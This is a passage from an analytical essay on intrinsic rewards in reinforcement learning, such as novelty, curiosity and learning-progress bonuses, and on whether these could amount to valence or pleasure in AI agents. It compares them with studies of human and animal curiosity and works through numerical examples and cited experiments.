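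Designers can add the same bonuses when they train a language model with reinforcement learning, but they must first decide what counts as a state. In the text adventure, the state is all the text so far, which grows with every command and never repeats within a game. Almost every count is 1, so a plain count bonus becomes a constant reward for continuing to play. A useful novelty bonus has to count something coarser, such as rooms, or use a pseudo-count that treats similar texts as nearly the same.

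A curiosity bonus for a language model playing a text game could reward the model for failing to predict the game's replies. This is ordinary sensory prediction error, and it has the same noisy-TV problem. If the game lets players roll dice, the model can collect a bonus forever by rolling them, because the results stay unpredictable.

The designers could instead reward the model for output to which it assigns a low probability. If the model gives "open door" a probability of 0.9 and chooses it, the surprise is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. If it chooses "lick statue", with a probability of 0.01, the surprise is 6.64 bits. The average surprise over the model's choices is the entropy of its policy, so this bonus is an entropy term placed in the reward, even if the designers call it curiosity. It also favours gibberish, since almost any string of random letters is improbable. A KL penalty would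 pull the model back towards the commands that the original model would have typed.

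## Does a bonus play the same part in learning as task reward?

Suppose the agent in the adventure game walks into a new room and finds a treasure. The treasure is worth 1 and the novelty bonus 0.1, so the program trains on a reward of 1.1. It would make the same update if the treasure were worth 1.1 and there were no bonus. Anyone who thinks the treasure gives the agent something like pleasure has to explain why the other 0.1 does not. The argument for treating them alike is short:

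1. If task reward is a form of valence, that is because of the part it plays in learning.
2. An intrinsic bonus plays the same part.
3. So if task reward is a form of valence, an intrinsic bonus is one too.

If a bonus and task reward play the same part in learning, doubts about whether an agent enjoys the bonus also apply to task reward. Random network distillation, for example, rewards an agent when one network fails to predict another network's meaningless outputs. Anyone who finds it absurd that an agent could enjoy this has a reason to doubt that it enjoys the task reward for collecting treasure.

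### Where rewards come from

One apparent difference is that the game awards the points for treasure, while the bonus comes from the agent's own history or predictions. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this difference disappears when we look at animals. Food lies outside an animal, but the signal that trains the animal comes from its own brain, as does every reward signal, whether the trigger is a pat on the head, a drink of water or a memory. Curiosity also often needs something external, such as the mechanical puzzles that Harry Harlow's monkeys worked on for hours without a prize. Barto therefore treats the learner as one part of the organism and places the source of reward in the rest of it. On this view, points and bonuses both come from outside the learner.

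Barto explains why most psychologists rejected the idea that exploring is rewarding only because it has led to food in the past, as a sound becomes attractive when it predicts cheese. Children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the connection. The chance to explore also stays attractive when no food follows, unlike a sound that has stopped predicting food. Hungry rats sometimes explore instead of eating, and they will cross electrified grids to reach new places. Barto concludes that intrinsic rewards are as basic as food, and that in a reinforcement learner they belong in the reward itself rather than in the learned value estimates.

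### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which rewards a learner should get if all that matters is how many meals it eats in its lifetime. They called this number its fitness, tried many reward functions, and kept the one that led to the highest fitness.

In their first experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it one step after opening the box. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. Some agents lived for 10,000 steps and could find food throughout. Others lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The best reward functions were these:

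| Situation | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.3 or 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.05 |

Both reward functions favour opening boxes, although opening a box doesn't feed the agent. Agents with the second function spent the first half of their lives running between empty boxes and opening them, so they had already learned to do this when the food arrived. This behaviour looks like play, but every reward in those 10,000 steps was negative. On the reward account, the agent therefore felt displeasure throughout, and opening a box only reduced it. Singh and colleagues note that negative rewards for hunger can help a learner explore, because they make its initial value estimates, which are near zero, optimistic by comparison. The rewards may therefore have been negative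 because of where the estimates started, rather than because the agent was doing badly.

In the second experiment, an agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the agent couldn't see it from a distance. Singh and colleagues combined a reward for eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus. With these weights, an action the agent hasn't taken for ten steps earns about six times as much as a worm. Agents with this reward ate 409 worms on average in 10,000 steps, while agents that moved at random ate 61. Agents rewarded only for eating ate about one, because they kept looking where they had found food before.

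Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Eating contributes to an animal's reproductive success more directly than play does, but both are only steps towards it. The researchers also think evolution probably made exploration and play pleasant because both contributed to this success. Their experiments support the claim about reward better than the claim about pleasure. They show that a search for useful rewards can produce a bonus that trains the agent in the same way as food, but they don't measure pleasure.

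### Fading, separate values and means to an end

A treasure gives a reward of 1 however often the agent has found one, but most novelty and curiosity bonuses shrink with experience, because designers usually want exploration to stop once it is no longer useful. The shrinking affects how long a bonus matters, but not what it does on the step when the agent receives it. Similarly, a meal is worth less to an animal that has just eaten.

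The question is harder when an agent estimates the value of each kind of reward separately. Burda and colleagues' agents had one value head for each kind and never trained on a single sum like 1.1, and a point of treasure was not interchangeable with a point of novelty. Suppose a move turns out 0.2 worse than expected for treasure and 0.3 better for novelty. With double weight on treasure, the combined advantage is 2 × (−0.2) + 0.3 = −0.1, so the move becomes less likely. On the prediction-error account, we could describe this as one slightly bad experience or as a bad one and a good one together. But both numbers enter the same update in the same way, so the bonus still plays the same part as task reward, with a different weight.

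For the designers, the bonus is only a means to an end, since they want treasure and would drop the bonus if it stopped helping. But their aims don't determine what part the bonus plays in the agent's learning. Similarly, evolution may have favoured a taste for sugar only because sugar kept our ancestors alive, but sugar still tastes good.

### Potential-based shaping

Some added rewards are means to an end in a stricter sense, because they cannot change which behaviour is best. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), which is a guess at how promising it is. The agent then receives an extra reward for moving from s to s′:

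F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, the hall has a potential of 1 and the crypt, which is close to the treasure, has a potential of 3. Going from the hall to the crypt gives a bonus of 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7. Going back gives 0.9 × 1 − 3 = −2.1. The round trip has a discounted total of 1.7 + 0.9 × (−2.1) = −0.19, so the agent gains nothing by walking in circles. Over a whole game, the potentials of the rooms in between cancel. If the game ends in a state with a potential of zero, the discounted total is minus the starting room's potential, whatever the agent did.

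Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. They also prove that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to do so unless we know more about the environment.

A novelty bonus has no such guarantee. Suppose one corridor leads to 20 empty new rooms, each with a bonus of 0.1, another leads to a treasure worth 1, and there is only time for one corridor. The bonus can make the empty rooms the better choice. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that intrinsic bonuses often change the best policies without the designers intending it.

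The accounts of valence also have different implications for shaping. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with each state's potential added to its value estimates. Wiewiora proves that the two make the same updates if they have the same experiences. They also behave identically with almost any of the usual ways of choosing actions.

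In our example, the learner with shaping might start with estimates of zero for both rooms. When it enters the crypt and finds nothing, it receives a shaping reward of 1.7, so δ = 1.7 + 0 − 0 = 1.7. The other learner starts with estimates of 1 and 3 and receives no reward, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7. On the reward account, only the first learner has had a good experience. On the prediction-error and reinforcement accounts, the two do not differ. If valence depends on the part a signal plays in learning, the reward account is wrong here, because different starting estimates have the same effect on learning as the shaping reward.

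Designers can convert an ordinary bonus into a shaping reward. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives a method for this, as an alternative to reducing the weight of the bonus until the unwanted behaviour stops. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the method in effect subtracts all the bonuses at the last step of an episode. Without discounting, an agent that receives a bonus of 0.1 on each of 100 steps would lose 10 at the end. On the reward account, it has many small pleasures followed by a severe displeasure. On the prediction-error account, it may have neither. If its value estimates account for the coming subtraction, estimated future value falls by 0.1 with each bonus of 0.1, and δ is zero throughout.

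Ordinary bonuses play the same part in learning as task reward while they last, because an agent may give up task reward to get them. But a fully trained agent would never make that trade for shaping rewards, so they don't play the same part.

### Does valence have to track a goal?

The argument for equal treatment also assumes that if task reward is valence, it is valence because of the part it plays in learning. The reason may instead be that treasure, unlike novelty, is the agent's goal.

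Berg holds that valence depends on goals. Cool water, for example, is pleasant to someone who is too hot and unpleasant to someone who is cold. If the adventurer's only goal is treasure, entering an empty new room hasn't brought it any closer, and the bonus wrongly signals progress. But treasure was the designers' goal, and if the agent's goal is whatever training maximizes, novelty is part of that goal. Berg seems committed to this second reading, because Berg counts the gradient of any loss function as an evaluation relative to a goal.

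Berg also predicts that identical networks trained on different objectives will develop different internal evaluations, even if they perform equally well. Researchers could train two adventurers to collect the same amount of treasure, only one of them with a novelty bonus. If only the one trained with the bonus came to represent new rooms as good, this would be evidence that novelty had become a goal of its own for that agent.

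Standard reinforcement learning uses reward both to update the agent's estimates and as the quantity the agent tries to maximize. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that reward signals in people and animals play only the first role. They are evidence about something else, called "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. Similarly, signals from the retina help us judge how far away an object is, but the distance itself is not a signal in the eye. An artificially produced reward is like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source.

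On this view, a novelty bonus is evidence that new rooms are valuable. If only treasure has basic value, this evidence is misleading, since the agent receives 0.1 for an empty room. De Font-Reaulx points out that ordinary learning from prediction errors can reach the right values if the signal is correct on average. Such learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as sugar is for someone whose basic value is healthy eating. A count bonus becomes less misleading as it fades, but a bonus for prediction errors on a noisy television remains misleading indefinitely.

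A misleading signal can still be pleasant. Sugar tastes good to people who know it is bad for them. Similarly, a novelty bonus could be pleasant even if it is poor evidence about what matters to the agent. Anyone who excludes the bonus for being poor evidence must hold that only accurate signals can be pleasant.

It is also doubtful that learning is what matters. Barto describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When they were tested after eating freely, they ran more slowly even before they could learn that the food was now less rewarding, so hunger affected the appeal of food directly. In contrast, if a designer stops rewarding a simple reinforcement learner for treasure or for novelty, it carries on as before until its estimates change. The learner therefore differs from animals in the same way for both rewards.

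Butlin sees no reason to think that valenced experience in a machine requires continuing reinforcement learning. If it doesn't, the argument for equal treatment fails at its first step. A reward would matter only through the evaluative states it left in the agent, and we would have to look for those states separately for treasure and for novelty. The argument's failure would not show that treasure is the better candidate for pleasure.

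### Can a curious agent have a bad time?

Valence includes displeasure, so if a bonus is valence, it should sometimes be unpleasant. But bonuses based on visit counts, squared errors, information gain or empowerment are never negative. Bonuses based on learning progress can be negative when predictions get worse, but most agents trained on curiosity alone never receive a negative bonus. On the reward account, these agents never suffer, and the worst outcome for them is a world so familiar that they receive no bonus. Animals seem to be different. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whom Barto discusses, thought that moderate novelty is pleasant but too much is aversive.

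As with Tomasik's pole, the result also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. If a designer subtracts 0.05 from every bonus, an agent that previously could not suffer would count as suffering whenever it returns to a familiar room.

On the prediction-error account, a curious agent can feel displeasure without any negative rewards, because a fading bonus can fall short of what the agent expects. Suppose the agent's only reward is a count bonus for entering a room, with a weight of 0.1. The bonus is 0.100 on the first visit and 0.1/√2, or 0.071, on the second. If the agent expected 0.100 again, δ is about −0.029. The table shows the first four visits for an agent that always expects the last bonus to repeat and for a slower learner that moves its estimate halfway towards each bonus. Both start by expecting nothing.

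| Visit | Bonus | δ, expecting the last payment | δ, moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| 2 | 0.071 | −0.029 | +0.021 |
| 3 | 0.058 | −0.013 | −0.003 |
| 4 | 0.050 | −0.008 | −0.009 |

The slower learner is also disappointed, but later. Each update changes its estimate by a fixed fraction of δ. The estimate starts at zero and returns towards zero as the bonus disappears, so the positive and negative errors cancel over many visits, and small disappointments eventually offset all the pleasure of discovering the room. A treasure that always gives a reward of 1 causes no such disappointments, because δ starts positive and shrinks to zero.

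These negative errors occur only because the agent doesn't predict that the bonus will fade. If its input included the number of earlier visits, it could learn the schedule, and δ would average zero. The errors differ from boredom because an agent that correctly expects a dull room would have none.

### When is a change in reward only a change of label?

Choosing a zero is a problem whatever the designer's choices, because a program can add a constant c to a signal and subtract it again before use with no effect on learning or behaviour, as Thomas's objection to adding up prediction errors or rewards showed.

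The reward number can change without any change in the machine, because a computer stores a reward as a string of bits and the number depends on how we read them. The eight bits 10100100 stand for 164 in ordinary binary, −36 if the first bit is a minus sign, and 37 if we read them from right to left. We could also read every string as its usual number plus c, and describe the program as subtracting c again. If the agent's pleasure depends on the size of the number, we could make it happier by changing our notation. Thomas concludes that a measure of experience should be "representation robust", meaning that it stays the same under every reversible relabelling.

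A real novelty bonus is different because it changes what the agent does. If the program subtracted the bonus before using the reward, the agent would explore no more than it did without one. The argument therefore counts against identifying valence with a stored number, but not against identifying it with the number's effect.

Some of the quantities behind intrinsic bonuses pass Thomas's test. Mutual information, which defines empowerment, depends on the probabilities of outcomes, not their labels. The agent in the corner of the grid has the same empowerment whether we number the three squares it can reach 1, 2 and 3 or 164, −36 and 37. KL divergence also depends only on probabilities, so the adventurer who pulls the lever gains the same information however the program encodes an open gate. For continuous quantities, Thomas says that KL divergence is robust only if the relabelling is differentiable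 as well as reversible. Squared prediction error fails the test because doubling every feature value quadruples the error without changing what the agent can tell apart.

Information gain and empowerment have a natural zero, which task reward lacks. Zero information gain means the agent has learned nothing, and zero empowerment means it can influence nothing. But neither can be negative, so neither has a natural way to represent displeasure. And once a designer multiplies either quantity by a weight and adds it to the reward, the total is again a number whose zero we could move.

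A quantity can also pass the test without being a plausible measure of pleasure. Thomas gives the mutual information between an agent's perceptions and its actions as one example of a robust measure. An agent that has to dodge a different blow at every step would score very high on it. Thomas offers this example only to show that robust measures exist, and ends the talk without a satisfactory one.

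### Information and novelty in the brain

If the brains of humans and other animals value information and novelty on the same scale as food or money, that supports treating bonuses and task rewards alike.

There is good evidence that the brain values information and task reward on a shared scale. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Preference for Advance Information about Upcoming Rewards* (2009), Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let monkeys choose whether to find out early how much water they would get. The monkeys preferred to find out, even though the information didn't change the amount. Individual dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of both water and information, and they responded more strongly to information when the animal's preference for it was stronger.

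Kenji Kobayashi and Ming Hsu reported a similar finding in people in *Common Neural Code for Reward and Information Value* (2019). Their participants could pay for information about a lottery while a scanner measured their brain activity. In the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions involved in valuing things, the value of information and the value of the lotteries produced matching patterns of activity. This is weaker evidence about pure curiosity, because the information could also help people make better decisions about the lottery.

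Novelty may work differently. In *A Primate Temporal Cortex–Zona Incerta Pathway for Novelty Seeking* (2022), Takaya Ogasawara and colleagues studied monkeys that looked at familiar objects for a chance to see new ones. Neurons in the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain, became active when the monkeys expected a new object. When the researchers suppressed this region, the monkeys sought novelty less. Many of the dopamine neurons usually associated with reward did not appear to control this behaviour.

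So the case for treating a bonus like task reward may be stronger for a bonus based on information than for one based on novelty, although the information in the first two experiments was always about a reward. Even a shared dopamine signal would be limited evidence of shared pleasure, since animals without dopamine still seem to enjoy their food. The monkeys' neurons may have signaled how much the animals wanted the water and the information, rather than how much they liked them.

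## Does a curious agent's signal behave like interest?

Computer scientists call an agent curious when a certain kind of bonus makes it explore. Psychologists use the word for a state of mind that has typical causes, is about something and ends in a typical way. A bonus that matched this profile would be a better candidate for functional valence than one that only produced similar behaviour.

### Curiosity and interest in people

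Berlyne distinguished two kinds of exploration. In specific exploration, a person or animal tries to learn one particular thing, such as what made a noise. In diversive exploration, they look for any stimulation that will relieve boredom, as when someone flicks through magazines in a waiting room. Later psychologists often call both curiosity. But according to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022), Berlyne thought diversive exploration had motives quite different from curiosity.

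The best-known theory of specific curiosity, from Loewenstein's *The psychology of curiosity* (1994), holds that people become curious when they notice a gap in what they know, and that the gap feels like a deprivation. Jordan Litman added a second type, in which people look forward to discovering something and are not bothered by their ignorance. Noordewier (2020) treats deprivation and discovery as two motives within curiosity, and argues that their relative strength determines how curiosity feels.

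A gap in knowledge isn't enough to make someone curious. Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025) remark in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* that encyclopedias would be addictive if it were. The psychologist Paul Silvia found that people are interested in things that seem new or complex but that they feel able to understand. In a later study of aesthetic experience, *Aesthetic Emotions and Aesthetic People* (2015), interest rose with novelty (coefficient 0.39) and with understanding (0.28). Confusion also rose with novelty (0.20) but fell steeply with understanding (−0.56). So the same novelty can interest people or confuse them, depending on whether they can make sense of it.

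Erdemli and colleagues extend the second condition to include being able to cope with the answer. Someone may want to know whether their spouse is having an affair if they could leave or repair the marriage. If they can't afford a divorce, the same question may make them anxious, and they may avoid finding out.

Psychologists disagree about whether curiosity and interest are the same thing. Erdemli and colleagues use "curiosity" for wanting knowledge and "interest" for the enjoyment and engagement people feel once they have it. By these definitions, a bonus that an agent receives when it sees something new comes too late to be curiosity but at about the right time to be interest.

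### How the bonuses compare

| Signal | What triggers it | When it occurs | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human curiosity | A gap that seems worth closing and possible to close | Before the answer | With the answer, or when attention moves elsewhere |
| Novelty bonus | A new or rarely visited state | On arrival | Gradually, over many visits |
| Squared prediction error | A bad forecast | On arrival | When forecasts become accurate, so never for noise |
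| Information gain | A change in beliefs | On arrival | When nothing is left to learn |
| Learning progress | An improvement in forecasts | After an update | When improvement stops |
| Empowerment | Having many options | While the options last | Not with experience |

Novelty and prediction-error bonuses match only the first of Silvia's two conditions. An agent watching static keeps receiving them, even though people can't make sense of static. A learning-progress bonus comes closer because it requires the agent's errors to be shrinking. However, it measures progress the agent has already made, whereas people can sense before they start a puzzle that they will be able to understand it.

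Some theories say that people become curious only if they feel able to close a gap in their knowledge. Empowerment doesn't supply this sense of ability, because it isn't tied to any particular gap. For example, a person with many options may have no idea how to find out who wrote an anonymous letter.

None of the bonuses is about a particular question. Ady and colleagues borrow a term from the philosopher Ilhan Inan, who calls a concept "inostensible" if it describes something the thinker doesn't yet know. In their example, a detective story mentions a splash of dark fluid on a white wall. The reader can think about how the fluid got there without knowing the answer, and can recognize the answer on learning that two clergymen threw soup. By contrast, a bonus of 0.1 is the same whether the agent has found a new crypt or a new kitchen. A forward model makes a separate error for each feature,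 but squaring the errors and adding them up removes the information about what the agent got wrong.

Of the curiosity bonuses, the one for information gain ends most like interest does. Once the adventurer has seen the lever open the gate, pulling it again earns no bonus, just as a reader who knows about the soup has no reason to look it up again. A novelty bonus fades only gradually.

Curiosity can also fade without an answer. Ady and colleagues describe experiments in which people who failed to solve a puzzle were more willing to do extra work to see the solution immediately afterwards than 24 hours later. The bonus for an unvisited room, however, stays the same while the agent is elsewhere.

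### Can learned values supply the anticipation?

A reinforcement learner also estimates the value of future bonuses, and this estimate in some ways resembles anticipation. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 is worth 0.1 to an agent about to receive it, 0.09 one move earlier and 0.081 two moves earlier. Erdemli and colleagues describe a similar rise in human curiosity as the answer gets closer.

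A simple learner, however, acquires its estimate of the bonus only by visiting the place. Suppose a door leads to a library with a novelty bonus of 0.1/√N, where N is the number of visits, and after each visit the agent moves its estimate for the door halfway towards the bonus it received. The estimate is zero before the first visit, 0.05 before the second and 0.06 before the third, then declines. A person would be most curious before the first visit, when the agent's estimate is still zero.

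Ady and colleagues call intrinsic rewards "reactive" because an agent can't receive a reward for observing something until it has observed it. They cite Yasui (2020), who found that agents often explored much more effectively when the bonus was part of the value estimate rather than the reward. Something similar may happen in people. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008), the model that best fitted people's choices gave new stimuli a higher starting value than familiar ones, so a learner of this kind is drawn to a new option before it has any experience of it.

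A neural network can also generalize. If doors have usually led to new rooms, the network can assign a high value to a door the agent has never opened. That value is an expected amount of bonus, and it would be equally high for any door of the same kind. Suppose the adventurer finds a letter describing everything in the library. A person who only wanted to know what was there would no longer be curious, but the agent's visit count for the library is still zero, so the full bonus is still available. The value function therefore supplies anticipation like that of someone who expects the next magazine to be entertaining, rather than someone who wants an answer.

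### Five properties of specific curiosity

Ady and colleagues surveyed research on humans, animals and machines and drew up a list of five properties that they think a curious machine should have:

- Directedness: the learner takes actions aimed at finding the missing information. In one experiment, more people used a stairwell after researchers put a trivia question by the lift and said that the answer was on the stairs.
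- Cessation when satisfied: the motivation ends as soon as the learner has the answer, although a new question may follow at once.
- Voluntary exposure: the learner seeks out situations that will make it curious, as people do when they buy mystery novels.
- Transience: curiosity ends when something else takes the learner's attention.
- Coherent long-term learning: curiosity favours questions connected with what the learner already knows, so that its knowledge builds up around its interests.

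*Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) argues that intrinsic rewards produce behaviour unlike curiosity. Rewarding a learner for reaching a situation encourages it to return to that situation or to similar ones. But the situation that makes people curious is different from the one that satisfies them. For example, someone who sees part of the writing on a mug turns the mug round rather than continuing to stare at the same side.

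Repeating an action is sometimes the right way to answer a question. Ady and colleagues describe a person stepping on a floorboard several times to find out whether it is causing a noise. They argue that the person is in the same place each time but knows more after each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that states recur, but a learner's knowledge keeps changing.

This argument works against an agent whose input describes only its surroundings. If the input also described what the agent knew, the library would be a different state before and after the agent read the books, and the agent could learn to value the library only before reading them. Designers could build such an agent and still add a bonus to its reward, but most of the agents described so far have no such input.

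### A curious agent without intrinsic rewards

Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with the first three properties. It moved around an 11-by-11 grid and never received any reward from its environment. The central square stood for a bookshop. Whenever the agent entered it, the program picked one of nine squares near the top of the grid as a target, which stood for the answer to a question.

The agent then calculated a temporary value for every square, V_curious, which was lower the farther the square was from the target. It followed these values straight to the target, and the program then reset them all to zero. The agent also had lasting values, V, which it updated at each step with a modified prediction error:

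δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) − V_curious(s)

The temporary values were zero or negative, and subtracting a negative value increased δ. If V_curious was −3 and every other term was zero, δ was +3. Squares where the agent was curious therefore gained lasting value, and the bookshop gained the most because it was farthest from the targets. Over 30 runs of 5,000 steps, the agent learned to head for the bookshop, while the average value of the target squares stayed near zero.

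Ady and colleagues then removed one property at a time. Without directedness, the agent got stuck walking in circles and reached an average of 1.2 targets per run, with none in nearly half the runs. Without cessation, it went to its first target and stayed there for the rest of the run, making 4,996 further visits. Without the change to δ that produced voluntary exposure, it still went straight to each target but returned to the bookshop only by chance, and it averaged 54.2 targets, far fewer than the full agent.

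The experiment shows that behaviour resembling specific curiosity doesn't require a novelty or curiosity bonus. Ady and colleagues specified when the agent would be curious and where it would go, and gave it a perfect map. The agent also learned nothing when it arrived, because the target was only a marked square. They present the agent as an illustration and leave the problem of how a machine could notice a gap in its knowledge to future work.

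In another test, they changed the temporary values from negative to positive. The original agent planned with a penalty of 1 for each move until it reached the target, because some psychologists think unsatisfied curiosity is unpleasant. The new version had a positive value at the target and smaller positive values farther away. With the same random seed, the two agents behaved identically for 1,071 steps and reached a similar number of targets overall.

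So the minus sign in the original agent is not evidence that its curiosity is unpleasant. The accounts of valence also disagree about this agent. The planning costs were negative, the rewards from the environment were zero, and early in training the modified δ was positive whenever the agent was curious. We could call the walk to the target unpleasant, neutral or pleasant, depending on which of these numbers we picked.

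### Interestingness as compression progress

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) offers a theory of what makes things interesting. An observer stores its experiences and tries to encode them in as few bits as possible. Any regularity it discovers makes the code shorter. Newton's law of gravity, for example, shortens the description of many falling apples. Schmidhuber measures the beauty of an observation by how few bits the observer needs to encode it, and its interestingness by how fast that number is falling. The curiosity reward is the number of bits saved.

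Suppose the adventurer passes 100 doors, each either red or blue. Recording each colour separately takes 100 bits. If the adventurer then notices that the colours alternate, it can replace the record with a rule that takes, say, 10 bits, saving 90. The pattern stays just as simple after that, but it is no longer interesting. If the colours were random, the record would still take about 100 bits however long the adventurer studied it.

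Information theory usually measures surprise by how improbable an observation is. Schmidhuber rejects this as a measure of interest. Surprise is very low for an agent sitting in the dark and very high for one facing white noise, but both situations are boring because neither lets the agent improve how it encodes its observations.

The theory also allows for anticipation, because Schmidhuber's agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to further compression. It gets bored with things that it can already compress, that have resisted compression so far, or that would take too much effort. This comes close to Silvia's two conditions, novelty and a sense of being able to understand. Schmidhuber also says that the part of the agent that chooses actions should be able to observe the compressor's current state, which would give the agent the information about its own knowledge that Ady and colleagues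 find missing elsewhere.

The theory is less convincing as an account of human interest before any progress occurs. The reader of the detective story is curious about the stain before finding a shorter description of anything. Expected progress could explain this, but then interest would be a forecast of compression progress rather than the progress itself. The theory also ranks discoveries only by the number of bits they save. A person may care far more about a single bit, such as whether a medical test was positive, than about a pattern that makes wallpaper simpler to describe.

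Schmidhuber separates both beauty and interestingness from the pleasure of external rewards. A hot bath on a cold day may feel beautiful because it brings the body to the right temperature, and a song may seem beautiful because it recalls a first kiss, but his theory is not about these cases. The distinction is between sources of reward, and his agent still maximizes the total of external and curiosity rewards, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. Someone who thinks that valence is whatever the agent maximizes could accept this distinction and still count both kinds of reward as pleasures.

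### Do people follow learning progress?

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people choose activities by how fast they are improving. It analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In three of the families, the monsters' appearance determined which food they liked, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn.

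After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns to use as they liked. Ten and colleagues told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test, and gave the other 186 no goal. Everyone received one dollar regardless of score.

Players with no goal spent 33% of their time on the easiest family and 23% on the random one, yet nearly 30% of them mastered all three learnable families. Telling players to learn for a test raised the time they spent on the random family to 37%, although nobody could learn to predict it.

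Ten and colleagues then modelled how attractive each family was to each player:

attractiveness = w₁ × recent success + w₂ × learning progress

Recent success was the player's score over the last 15 guesses about that family, and learning progress was the difference in score between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. The analysis excluded 17 players who hadn't mastered any family. The model with both terms did better than models with only one for 71% of the remaining players with a goal and 74% of those without a goal, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

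Some players chose families mainly by learning progress, while others mainly preferred families where they made many mistakes. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the second. The second group increasingly turned to the random family, as an agent rewarded for prediction error would.

These results show that people can track and use their progress, but not that progress attracts everyone. After normalization, the average weight on learning progress was only 0.08 in the group without a goal and 0.06 in the group with one, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. Some players must have had negative weights, so they tended to leave a family when their score on it was changing.

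In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found a more consistent attraction. They let people explore several environments containing noisy but learnable sequences of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment when they were learning faster. When they moved, their choice depended on how much progress they expected to make and how new the environment looked.

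Researchers still disagree about how to measure learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for using the size of the change in performance, whether performance gets better or worse. This seems closer to human curiosity in at least one case. If a familiar lock suddenly stops opening, a person's predictions have got worse, but the person will probably be more curious about the lock. However, using absolute values also removes negative learning progress, one of the few ways a curiosity bonus could represent something bad.

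### People distracted by useless novelty

People also pursue novelty that teaches them nothing useful. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted the noisy-TV problem for human participants. Participants saw a picture with three disks below it, and clicking a disk took them to another picture. They had to find a goal picture five times, and the three goal pictures were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Of the 58 other pictures, 50 formed a random area, where two of the three disks led to another random picture and the third led back to the main path.

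In practice, each participant could find only one of the goals, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. Modirshanechi and colleagues assigned the value of that goal at random and analysed 57 participants. Some of those who had found the 4-franc goal still spent time in the random area on later rounds, although they knew that nothing better existed. Those who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to search for a better one, and their searches didn't get shorter between the second round and the fifth. An agent seeking information gain would have spent less time in the random area as the rounds went on.

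Forgetting the way back does not seem to explain this. When participants drew a map at the end, 30 of the 57 got the whole path right, from the traps at the start to the last picture before the goal, and at least 75% drew any given link on it.

Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four learning models, three with an intrinsic reward for novelty, information gain or surprise, and one with no intrinsic reward. The novelty model, which favours rarely seen pictures, fitted most participants best, and the information-gain model came second. By the fifth round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% by chance. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) reported an earlier experiment in which novelty also explained exploration better than surprise did. In the novelty model, people look for places they have rarely been, even when they know exactly how to get there.

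The model has about 30 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of what people did, which may not reflect how they thought. They also say it is unclear whether people explore the same way when they aren't seeking a reward. That limits the conflict with the results of the monster game, where scores earned no money and novelty had a different role.

Each click in the random area brought up a distinct picture, so the area was more like a television with many channels than a screen of static. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare it to endless scrolling on social media. People who scroll usually have no question in mind, so their behaviour looks more like Berlyne's diversive exploration than curiosity about something specific. An agent that gets stuck changing channels is therefore more like a human than critics of novelty bonuses sometimes suggest.

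### The bonus closest to interest

Learning progress matches interest best, especially if the agent uses the progress it expects to make. Like interest, it depends on there being something the agent doesn't yet understand but could, and it fades when there is nothing left to learn or the subject turns out to be noise. Research on people increasingly supports this comparison. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) describes evidence that people become curious partly because they judge that further exploration will teach them something.

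Novelty bonuses may still be the better match for restless browsing. *Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type* (2024) raises the possibility that "interest" covers several states. If so, no single bonus would have to match all of them.

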